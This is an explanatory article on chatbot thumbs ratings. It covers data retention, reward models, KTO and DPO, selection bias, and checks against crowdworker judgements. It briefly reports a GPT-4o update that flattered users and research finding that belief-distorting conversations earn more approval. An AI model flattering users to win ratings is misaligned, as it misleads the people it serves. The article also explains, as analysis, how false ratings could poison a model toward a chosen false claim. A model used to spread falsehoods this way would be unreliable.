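# Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Ratings in Chatbots: Reliability and Poisoning

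## What happens to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after the click?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beneath most answers. Clicking either one gives a thumbs rating, which is optional, takes a second, and usually has no visible result for the user.

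Companies use these ratings to monitor how a product is doing, to choose between versions of a model, and sometimes to train the model to give more of the answers people marked up and fewer of those they marked down. The ratings come from unpaid, unsupervised strangers. Some will be mistaken, some will hit the wrong button, and a few may lie. How much these bad ratings matter depends on what data the company stores and how it uses that data.

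### What the company receives

A training record has to include both the click and the text it refers to, because the click means nothing alone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the records that Meta built from heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Each contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the model's answer, and a label of 1 or 0. Thumbs ratings fit the same format, with 1 for up and 0 for down.

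A 0 in Meta's data means only that the user did not press the heart, since there is no opposite button. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes this problem by separating the user's real preference, the user's decision to act, and the feedback that the company observes. For example, the company can infer that a user who copies an answer liked it, but a user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or may not have needed a copy. A thumbs-down removes this ambiguity for the answers that get one, but most of it remains for the answers that nobody rates.

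Sometimes the record also includes a reason. To report a conversation in ChatGPT, a user presses thumbs-down, taps "Select an issue" and picks "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's reporting instructions. The same button therefore collects both safety reports and complaints about dull answers. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline for interface designers, similarly recommends that a thumbs-down open a box with reasons to tick and an optional comment field. Without a reason, a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was false, badly written or a refusal.

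The rating also changes what the company may do with the conversation around it. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Even then, if the user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its page *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Business customers' data is excluded from training unless they opt in, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

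*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists no separate storage period for rated chats. OpenAI generally keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days unless it has a security or legal reason to keep it or has already unlinked it from the account. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) connects the exception for unlinked chats to content that users have allowed it to train on. A chat already in a training set can therefore remain after the user deletes it.

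Anthropic, which makes Claude, is more specific. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), opting out of training does not cover material that a user rates. The company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?*, compared with 30 days for the ordinary data of users who decline training. It separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects the user but may also make it harder to notice that one person has submitted a long run of odd ratings. Anthropic does not train on chats from commercial products by default, but it may train on a chat once someone rates it. The owner of a company's account can switch off the rating buttons.

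Google can collect more than one conversation when a Gemini user submits feedback. Even if the user has turned off Keep Activity, the setting that lets Google use chats to improve its models, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Google collects the feedback, the last 24 hours of chats, and any files or data from connected apps in those chats. Trained staff review this material. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, and uses the data to develop its products and "machine-learning technologies".

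So with all three companies, a rating can send far more than the thumbs-up or thumbs-down itself, and it can allow that data to be used for training even if the user had opted out. This matters for manipulation because the user wrote much of that data. Someone trying to mislead a model chooses the prompt as well as the label.

### Monitoring, A/B tests and training

The least invasive use of ratings is monitoring. A company tracks the positivity rate, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. If the rate drops after a release, engineers have a reason to look for a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that turned out to flatter users. The company watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days before it started to reverse the update.

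An A/B test compares model versions on randomly assigned groups of real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes running such tests on a small number of users before launch and comparing thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Random assignment should give both groups about the same mix of generous and harsh raters, so their habits largely cancel out. But it doesn't correct for a version that earns more thumbs-up by being more charming. The clicks in an A/B test help decide which model everyone gets, even though no model learns from them. A company that never trained on ratings could therefore drift towards models that please raters by picking winners this way.

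In monitoring and A/B tests, a mistaken click is one count among thousands, but in training it stays attached to a particular prompt and answer and pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Preference-trained models are models adjusted after their initial training so that people rate their answers more highly. Thumbs ratings can enter that adjustment by two main routes.

### The route through a reward model

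Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version. Developers first train the language model on examples of good answers. They then have people choose between pairs of its answers and fit the reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher reward.

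With thumbs ratings, the middle step changes. There are no pairs, so the reward model learns to predict the click itself. Han and colleagues did this for Meta's hearts, using a version of the Llama 3 language model whose output layer they replaced with one that classifies answers. They fitted it with the binary cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no predictions:

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[s_i \log p_\phi(x_i,y_i) + (1-s_i)\log\big(1-p_\phi(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

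$N$ is the number of records. For record $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt together with the conversation before it, $y_i$ is the answer, and $s_i$ is the label, 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The reward model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, are $\phi$, and $p_\phi(x_i,y_i)$ is its predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The logarithm is natural. If the model predicts 0.9 and the user clicked thumbs-up, the record adds $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11, to the sum. If the user clicked thumbs-down, it adds $-\log 0.1$, about 2.30. Training changes $\phi$ to make the average as small as possible, and confident wrong predictions add the most to the sum.

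The reward model then takes the place of the users. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Formally, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. $r_\phi$ is the reward, for instance the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and over the answers the model writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and the positive number $\beta$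 sets the price of straying from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues explain why the price is needed: the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the language model could wander off into answers that score well for bad reasons.

In this last stage, the reward model, not users, scores the answers. Nobody has seen these answers before, and their prompts may have no ratings. This makes a small number of clicks useful, but it also means a bias among the few people who click can affect the answers everyone else gets.

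Developers can combine such a score with others instead of relying on it alone. OpenAI used its thumbs-based reward signal alongside others, and Meta combined the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, reports that its developers judged models of user clicks unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. They kept them only as extra scores in rejection sampling, in which a model writes several candidate answers and the answers to use are chosen by ranking.

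### The direct route: KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does without the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed its shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

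$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a thumbs-up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

with

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)},\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of rated answers. The term $r_\theta$ is positive if the model is more likely than the reference model to give answer $y$, and negative if it is less likely. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved overall, across all the answers $y'$ it might give. A thumbs-up answer therefore counts as a gain only to the extent that its probability has grown by more than this overall drift. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $v$ is the resulting value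 of the answer, and $\beta$ controls how quickly that value levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable answers. $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two fits the answer, and is there only to keep the loss from going below zero.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require many fresh answers from the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing any negative result with zero. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes BCO, a similar method that also learns from separate sets of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers and differs mainly in how it sets this reference point.

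Real ratings seldom split evenly, which affects the choice of weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight of the good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If a product collects nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down and $\lambda_D=1$, this gives a $\lambda_U$ between 6 and 9. Each thumbs-down, including any mistaken or dishonest one, then counts six to nine times as much as a thumbs-up.

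KTO also partly limits the effect of bad labels. An example's influence on the model is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is the number inside $\sigma$. This factor peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$ and falls below 0.01 when $u$ reaches 5 or −5. An answer with a thumbs-up therefore has little influence if the model strongly disfavours it. This helps when the label is wrong, but it slows learning when the label is right and the example is hard to learn. The protection is absent when training begins, because the model and its reference are still identical and $u$ is zero for every example.

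### Why a choice between two answers tells more

A thumbs-up means that one user found an answer good enough. That standard varies with the person, the topic and the day, and the click does not record what it was. Two answers with a thumbs-up get the same rating even if one is far better.

When the same person chooses between two answers to the same prompt, much of this drops out. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual description of such choices, puts the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at

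$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the underlying quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Add the same amount to both qualities, because the topic puts people in a good mood, and the difference stays as it was. Single ratings get no such cancellation. The developers in *CharacterFlywheel* found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied a great deal between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could thus lower its error by recognising the task instead of judging the answer.

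The conversion also works in only one direction. A developer can split a pair into one "good" and one "bad" example, although this loses some accuracy because the losing answer may have been decent. The developer can't rebuild a pair from two thumbs on unrelated prompts. Thumbs do provide some information that pairs lack, since the winner of a pair may still be bad and a thumbs-down would have recorded that.

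Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the standard way to train directly on pairs. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective above. Its best possible solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry difference that term cancels, which leaves

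$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A mislabelled pair therefore pulls harder the more firmly the model disagrees with it, the reverse of what happens in KTO.

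Single labels may be good enough for training. Ethayarajh and colleagues call them a "weaker signal" but expected volume to compensate, since they are cheaper and quicker to collect. In their experiments on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO, which trains on single labels, matched or beat DPO, which trains on comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. KTO still beat DPO on one 7-billion-parameter model when they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 percent. But the experiments used research datasets in which people had compared answers, and the researchers converted those comparisons into good and bad labels. They did not test KTO on clicks from a live chatbot.

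### One prompt, two answers

Suppose users ask a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4. One user gives "Canberra" a thumbs-up, and another gives "Sydney" a thumbs-down.

When a reward model is used, cross-entropy training pushes its predicted chance of a thumbs-up towards 1 for "Canberra" and towards 0 for "Sydney". Suppose the predictions settle at 0.8 and 0.3 because other records also influence the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give the answer with the higher score. With $\beta=0.5$, the best solution gives "Canberra" a probability of about 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.20. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.1$, "Canberra" rises above 0.99, so a moderate gap in predicted approval can lead the chatbot to give one answer almost every time.

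KTO moves the probabilities the same way. With both weights at 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the average loss starts at 0.500. It falls to 0.494 if the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.7 and that of "Sydney" falls to 0.3, but rises to 0.505 if both become 0.5. Training lowers the loss, so it makes "Canberra" more likely. DPO would need one person to have preferred "Canberra" to "Sydney", and the same shift to 0.7 and 0.3 would then lower its loss from 0.693 to 0.671.

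If the two ratings were swapped, all of these methods would push the model towards "Sydney" just as readily, because none of their formulas includes whether an answer is correct. In the toy case, any probability that "Sydney" loses must go to "Canberra", because there are only two possible answers. A real model has an enormous number of possible answers, and a single thumbs-down on "Sydney" does not determine whether the lost probability goes to "Canberra" or to "Melbourne".

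### Disagreement, carelessness and false ratings

A user who gives "Sydney" a thumbs-up may sincerely believe that Sydney is the capital. This is honest disagreement, where the rating matches the user's own view but that view differs from other people's or from the facts. On questions of taste, such as how long an answer should be, neither side has to be wrong.

A user who knows the right rating can also make a careless error by hitting the wrong button. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of pressing the wrong thumb "for just about the fifth time now" and finding no way to correct it. Clicking without reading the answer is also a careless error.

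A user may also give a thumbs-up to an answer they know is wrong, as a joke, out of spite or to influence the model. This is a false rating, which means the user knows it does not match their own view of the answer.

Engineers call wrong labels in training data "label noise," whatever their cause, so the term covers both careless errors and deliberately false ratings. Whether honest disagreement counts as noise depends on what the label is meant to record. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a false answer they sincerely believe, the rating is correct as a record of what they liked but not of whether the answer was true.

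Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change a model's behaviour. A false rating given as a joke is not poisoning, though it may do the same damage. Targeted poisoning tries to change one chosen claim or behaviour, such as getting a chatbot to name Sydney as Australia's capital, rather than make the model worse in general.

A user who sincerely holds a mistaken belief, one who taps the wrong button and one who deliberately gives a false rating can leave identical records in the company's database, with the same prompt, the same answer and a 1. Differences show up only across many records. Accidental ratings tend to be spread over many different answers and partly cancel out, while a shared misconception or an organised campaign produces many wrong ratings on the same point, all in the same direction.

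## Who rates chatbot answers, and how often?

Most answers never get a rating, so the few people who click strongly influence what a company learns from the buttons. The rating rate depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or users. Someone who rates one answer in a month counts as a user who rates, but has rated only one of perhaps a hundred messages. One rate can therefore be many times another, even when both describe the same behaviour.

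### How often people click

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed the logs of Cider Chat, an assistant built into the software that Google's developers use to write code. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 randomly sampled developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, containing about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Each conversation belongs to one person, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers rated anything. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so casual visitors don't explain the low figure.

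Hearts are even rarer on Meta AI, where users have to press and hold a message to leave one. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. Hearts made up 100,000 of the million examples in their training set. Meta would need about 100 million messages to collect that many, unless it used some hearts more than once.

Users gave ratings much more often on BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) examined 227,637 conversations from the bot's first three and a half months. It found that 31% of users rated something and 19% of conversations contained a rating. Users liked 2.26% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%, a combined rate about eight times that for turns in Cider Chat. These users had come to try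 an experimental bot and had agreed to share their conversations for research, so they may have been more willing to help than developers in the middle of a job.

Ratings also cluster within conversations. The average BlenderBot conversation had about 12 messages from the bot. If every message had the same 4.5% chance of being rated, about 42% of conversations that long would have contained a rating, more than twice the actual share.

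A minority of raters can supply most of the ratings. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers a tool that comments on the grammar of essays by English learners, with like and dislike buttons on each comment. Students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. Of the 259 students who rated any comments, 188 did so only once. The other 71 supplied 400 of the 588 ratings (68%), and the ten most frequent raters had a median of 18.5 each. If a company counts every click equally, a typical student in that group of ten has as much influence as about 18 students who clicked once. Almost half of all students in the study never opened the tab that held the comments, so they had no chance to rate any.

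People respond far more often when someone asks them to. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants tested an AI agent for analysing genetic data and submitted feedback after each completed analysis. They sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations, or 86.5%. One analysis could take several conversations, so the response rate per analysis may have been higher. But 11 trial participants who know that the researchers want their opinion are very different from the public using a free chatbot.

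| Product | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat, 2025 | Turns with a thumbs rating | 0.6% |
| Cider Chat, 2025 | Conversations with a thumbs rating | 2% |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Messages with a heart | 0.1% |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Bot messages with a thumbs rating | about 4.5% |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Conversations with a thumbs rating | 19% |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Users who gave a thumbs rating | 31% |
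| Essay comments, 2026 | Viewed comments with a like or dislike | about 3% |
| Genomics agent, 2026 | Requested feedback submissions per conversation | 86.5% |

### Who clicks, and on what

There is little public evidence about who rates chatbot answers. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had given a thumbs rating. This figure can't be used to estimate the share of all ChatGPT users who rate answers, because the researchers sought people who had submitted feedback and screened part of the sample for it. Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, but the association was weak. Among the 78 people who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was that they did not know about them (34.6%).

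Whether people notice the buttons depends on the design. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) compared the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found that some were hard to find or used unclear terms. A company can therefore change the share of users who rate answers by moving a button, even if the answers stay the same.

Hostile users of BlenderBot 3 rated its messages less often than other users did. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Users rated about 3.1% of the bot's messages in these conversations and 5.0% in the others. The adversarial conversations still supplied about a fifth of all the ratings because there were so many of them.

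How often people give feedback also depends on the type of conversation. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and chats in which people bond with the AI, and that users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes how people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A dataset of clicks therefore overrepresents some kinds of conversation.

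People also express satisfaction and frustration in different places. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of developers' follow-up messages to Cider Chat, and classed about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. They suggest this is partly because developers often have to object to a bad answer to get a better one, while praising a good answer doesn't help them finish the task. Most turns were neutral, but someone who looked only at the positive and negative messages would think Cider Chat mostly annoyed people.

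### How selection bias distorts the positivity rate

Selection bias arises when the cases in a sample differ systematically from those left out. Thumbs ratings have this bias whenever satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to click.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time, dissatisfied users rate 3%, and everyone rates honestly. The 90,000 satisfying answers receive 450 thumbs-up, and the 10,000 unsatisfying ones receive 300 thumbs-down. The positivity rate is 450 out of 750, or 60%, although 90% of the answers satisfied the user.

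If dissatisfied users become half as likely to click, perhaps because the company has added a form to fill in after each thumbs-down, the bad answers receive 150 thumbs-down instead of 300, and the positivity rate rises to 75% with no change in quality. If the company had instead halved the number of bad answers, and users had kept their original habits, there would have been 475 thumbs-up and 150 thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 76%. An engineer could hardly tell these two cases apart from the dashboard, even with the total number of ratings, which would be 600 in the first case and 625 in the second.

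The positivity rate can rise while answer quality falls. For example, if the share of answers that satisfy users falls to 85% but dissatisfied users click half as often as before, the positivity rate rises from 60% to 65%.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds, the number of thumbs-up for each thumbs-down:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

Here $P$ is the observed positivity rate and $q$ is the true share of satisfying answers. A satisfied user leaves a rating with probability $a$, and a dissatisfied user with probability $b$. In the first example, the true odds are 9 to 1, but $a/b$ is one sixth, so the observed odds are only 1.5 to 1. If both groups become twice as likely to click, $a/b$ and $P$ stay the same. More ratings reduce the random error in the estimate but do not remove the bias.

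### Fourteen months of Claude ratings

The largest public description of thumbs ratings is in *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They studied conversations that might distort users' beliefs or decisions and found that these got more thumbs-up than average. To follow changes over time, they used rated Claude conversations, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary ones. Their sample contains 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. They drew about 42,857 from each full month, so the sample size doesn't measure how many people rate answers or whether that number grew.

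The positivity rate was 75.7% in October 2024, fell to 72.8% in December, and stayed above 80% from March 2025. It was 83.7% in October 2025 and 79.8% over the whole period. With more than 42,000 ratings in a month, chance alone would move the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points either way if the ratings were independent, so the eight-point rise over the year is almost certainly a real change in the ratings.

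By the formula above, the whole rise from October to October would follow if dissatisfied users became about 40% less likely to click while everything else, including the answers, stayed the same. No evidence shows that this happened, but the ratings alone can't rule it out.

Sharma and colleagues warn that users choose whether to rate an answer and may do so mainly when it is notably good or bad. The raters and their topics may also have changed over time. Software development was the largest category in the sample, but its share fell over the period, while the shares of mental health and personal relationships grew. The researchers suggest that as models improve, users may have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations make up more of the feedback.

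Such a shift can raise the average by itself. Suppose coding conversations always get 70% thumbs-up and personal ones always get 90%. An even mix gives 80%, and a mix with 60% personal conversations gives 82%, though neither kind has improved. Sharma and colleagues still consider trends within the rated data informative, which is reasonable for their purpose of spotting patterns that deserve watching. The trend is much weaker evidence about whether Claude's answers got better.

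### Comparisons that survive the bias

Ratings are most reliable in a randomised A/B test, because both versions face a similar mix of raters. As long as the new version does not change people's willingness to click, $a/b$ is the same for both versions and cancels out when one divides one version's odds by the other's. Suppose the old version gets 60% thumbs-up and the new one 65%, with users who click as in the first example. The test correctly shows that the new version is better, but the 5-point gain in thumbs-up reflects a rise of only 1.8 points in the true share of satisfying answers, from 90% to 91.8%.

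The condition can fail if, for example, a friendlier version makes satisfied users click 0.6% of the time instead of 0.5%. Its positivity rate then rises from 60% to 64%, even though no more users are satisfied. Since Meta AI's users often leave hearts when they say goodbye, a version that ends conversations more warmly could collect more hearts without answering any question better. The test also gives little weight to people who never click, so a new version that helps frequent raters can win even if it makes things worse for everyone else.

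Tests also need to be large because ratings are sparse. Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta AI users to three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. At about one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts would yield only about 1,000 hearts. Even if each heart were independent of the others, the counts for two equally good versions could easily differ by several percent by chance.

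Trends in ratings over time are hard to interpret because users aren't randomly assigned to each period, and users leaving makes this harder. Han and colleagues found that new Meta AI users who gave a larger share of thumbs-down on their first day were less likely to be active in the second week. Each extra 10 percentage points in that share was associated with 7% lower odds of being active. In Cider Chat, too, developers whose messages were more negative were somewhat less likely to return. Neither result proves that bad answers drove people away, but if unhappy users leave and contented ones stay, the positivity rate can rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

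Comparisons between products are even less reliable, because the users, tasks and buttons all differ. About 51% of BlenderBot 3's ratings were positive, against 80% of Claude's and 92% of those on the essay tool's comments. Yet all three products could have satisfied users 90% of the time. For that to be true, dissatisfied users would have to be almost nine times as likely as satisfied ones to click a rating button on BlenderBot, a little over twice as likely on Claude, and somewhat less likely on the essay tool.

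Comparing languages or user groups within one product raises the same difficulty. Suppose 90% of answers satisfy users in each of two languages, and satisfied users in either language rate 0.5% of the time. If dissatisfied users rate 3% of the time in one language and 1% in the other, the positivity rates will be 60% and 82%. The company might spend money on fixing answers in the first language that were no worse than those in the second. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that people gave broadly similar types of feedback across demographic groups. However, their respondents did not represent ChatGPT's users, and the survey did not measure how willingness to click depends on satisfaction.

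A company can check a comparison between groups against a measure that doesn't depend on who clicks. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot using two samples from 2024, each of about 100,000 conversations. One was a random sample of all conversations, and the other contained only conversations with a thumbs rating. Because of "potential for strong selection bias", the researchers relied mainly on the random sample, in which a language model judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task. The kinds of work with high completion rates also tended to have a high share of positive ratings, with a correlation above 0.75. So self-selection had not greatly changed how the kinds of work ranked, though it may have shifted the percentages. The language model was only a rough judge, since people agreed with it on a separate set of chats about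 as weakly as they agreed with each other.

A study of ChatGPT use, quoted in National Review, similarly found that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than requests to carry out a task, both in users' feedback and in a classifier's ratings. Because the two measures agree, the difference is less likely to come only from who chose to give feedback.

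## Do the ratings agree with independent judgements of quality?

Average ratings for categories of work can match an independent measure of quality even when many individual clicks are wrong, but training depends on the individual clicks. The most direct public check of individual clicks dates from 2022 and covers BlenderBot 3, Meta's research chatbot. BlenderBot 3's answers were much worse than those of current chatbots, so the percentages are out of date, though the reasons behind them still apply.

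### The BlenderBot 3 check

Xu and colleagues showed messages from the bot to crowdworkers, who are paid per task to label data. Three crowdworkers judged each message good or bad, and the majority decided. Many of these messages already had a like or dislike from the user who received them, and users who disliked a message could pick a reason from a menu.

| What the user did | Messages in total | Messages checked | Judged good | Change in the odds of "good" |
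|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% | × 1.8 |
| Did not rate it | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% | none |
| Disliked it, other reason | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% | ÷ 2.0 |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% | ÷ 4.1 |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% | ÷ 5.6 |
| Disliked it as off topic | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% | ÷ 7.6 |

By the crowdworkers' standard, about 27,200 of the 55,800 disliked messages (49%) were good, so a company that treated every dislike as proof of a bad answer would have been wrong about half the time. This estimate weights each reason for disliking a message by how often users chose it, because the crowdworkers checked every message marked inappropriate but only about 6% of those marked nonsensical.

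An unrated message had an 82.5% probability of being good, or odds of about 4.7 to 1. A like raised the odds to 8.7 to 1, but the probability rose only to 89.7% because most messages were good anyway, so a like added little to what an engineer would already have assumed. A dislike divided the odds by about five and lowered the probability to 49%, which was a good reason to review the message but not enough to conclude that it was bad.

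Users were better at spotting bad messages than the 49% suggests. Scaling the crowdworkers' verdicts up to all the bot's messages implies that users disliked about 5.8% of the bad ones and 1.2% of the good ones, making a bad message nearly five times as likely to get a dislike. But good messages outnumbered bad ones by about 4.5 to 1, so the two groups received almost equal numbers of dislikes.

If users keep the same rating habits with a better chatbot, one whose messages are good 95% of the time, about 80% of its dislikes will fall on good messages. Users may become choosier as models improve, but a better model does not automatically make a thumbs-down more trustworthy.

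Likes were less informative when users were hostile. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial, crowdworkers judged 80.9% of liked messages good, only slightly more than the 76.6% of unrated ones. In the other conversations, they judged 91.7% of liked messages and 84.8% of unrated ones good. Dislikes were less affected, and the researchers concluded that much of the feedback from hostile conversations was genuine.

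An earlier check on the same project had almost the opposite result. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Three crowdworkers again saw each message, but a single dislike was enough to label it disliked, which made users' dislikes easier to confirm than their likes.

The labelling rule can change the result a lot. If three crowdworkers each independently have a 40% chance of disliking a message, at least one will dislike it 78% of the time, but a majority will dislike it only 35% of the time. The earlier check also used a smaller version of the bot, with 3 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, so the labelling rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, "79% of dislikes were right" and "51% of dislikes were right" both fairly summarise what crowdworkers thought of BlenderBot.

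Crowdworkers and users also gave different reasons for disliking messages. Users of the smaller bot marked messages as off topic only slightly more often than as nonsensical or incorrect. When crowdworkers disliked its messages, they chose "off topic" 73% of the time. This disagreement makes it harder for a company to learn what went wrong.

### What a crowdworker doesn't know

Crowdworkers read a conversation without having the user's problem, so they can miss faults that the user noticed. A programmer may click thumbs-down because a script gave an error when run, even though it looks fine to someone who only reads it. A pharmacist may reject an answer because of one wrong dose that a layperson would miss. In such cases the user is right and the majority of the three crowdworkers is wrong, but the comparison counts the user's click as a mistake.

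In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators' preferences often differ from those of real users. They had a model summarise what users had asked for in their messages, and gave judges this summary as a checklist. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often preferred the model's default answer to the one written to fit the user's wishes, but it chose the latter more often when it had the checklist. This is partly to be expected, since the judge then had the same instructions as the writer, but it shows how much an outside judge can miss by reading only the request. Even with the checklists, human judges agreed with one another in only 63% of comparisons.

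Giving AI judges background information about the user doesn't make them match the user's preferences either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on notes about the person. A language model acting as judge saw the same notes, yet it predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. Always guessing the more common choice would have scored about the same. The AI judges picked the personalised answer far more often than the people did.

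Independent human judges can also be an unreliable standard. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had built for preference training. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If two careful outsiders agree this rarely, a user can disagree with one of them without being wrong. However, choosing between two similar answers is probably harder than answering BlenderBot's good-or-bad question, so these figures don't apply directly to BlenderBot's ratings.

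None of this gives users special authority over facts, and people sometimes like agreeable answers that are wrong.

### Noise or information: the dispute over written feedback

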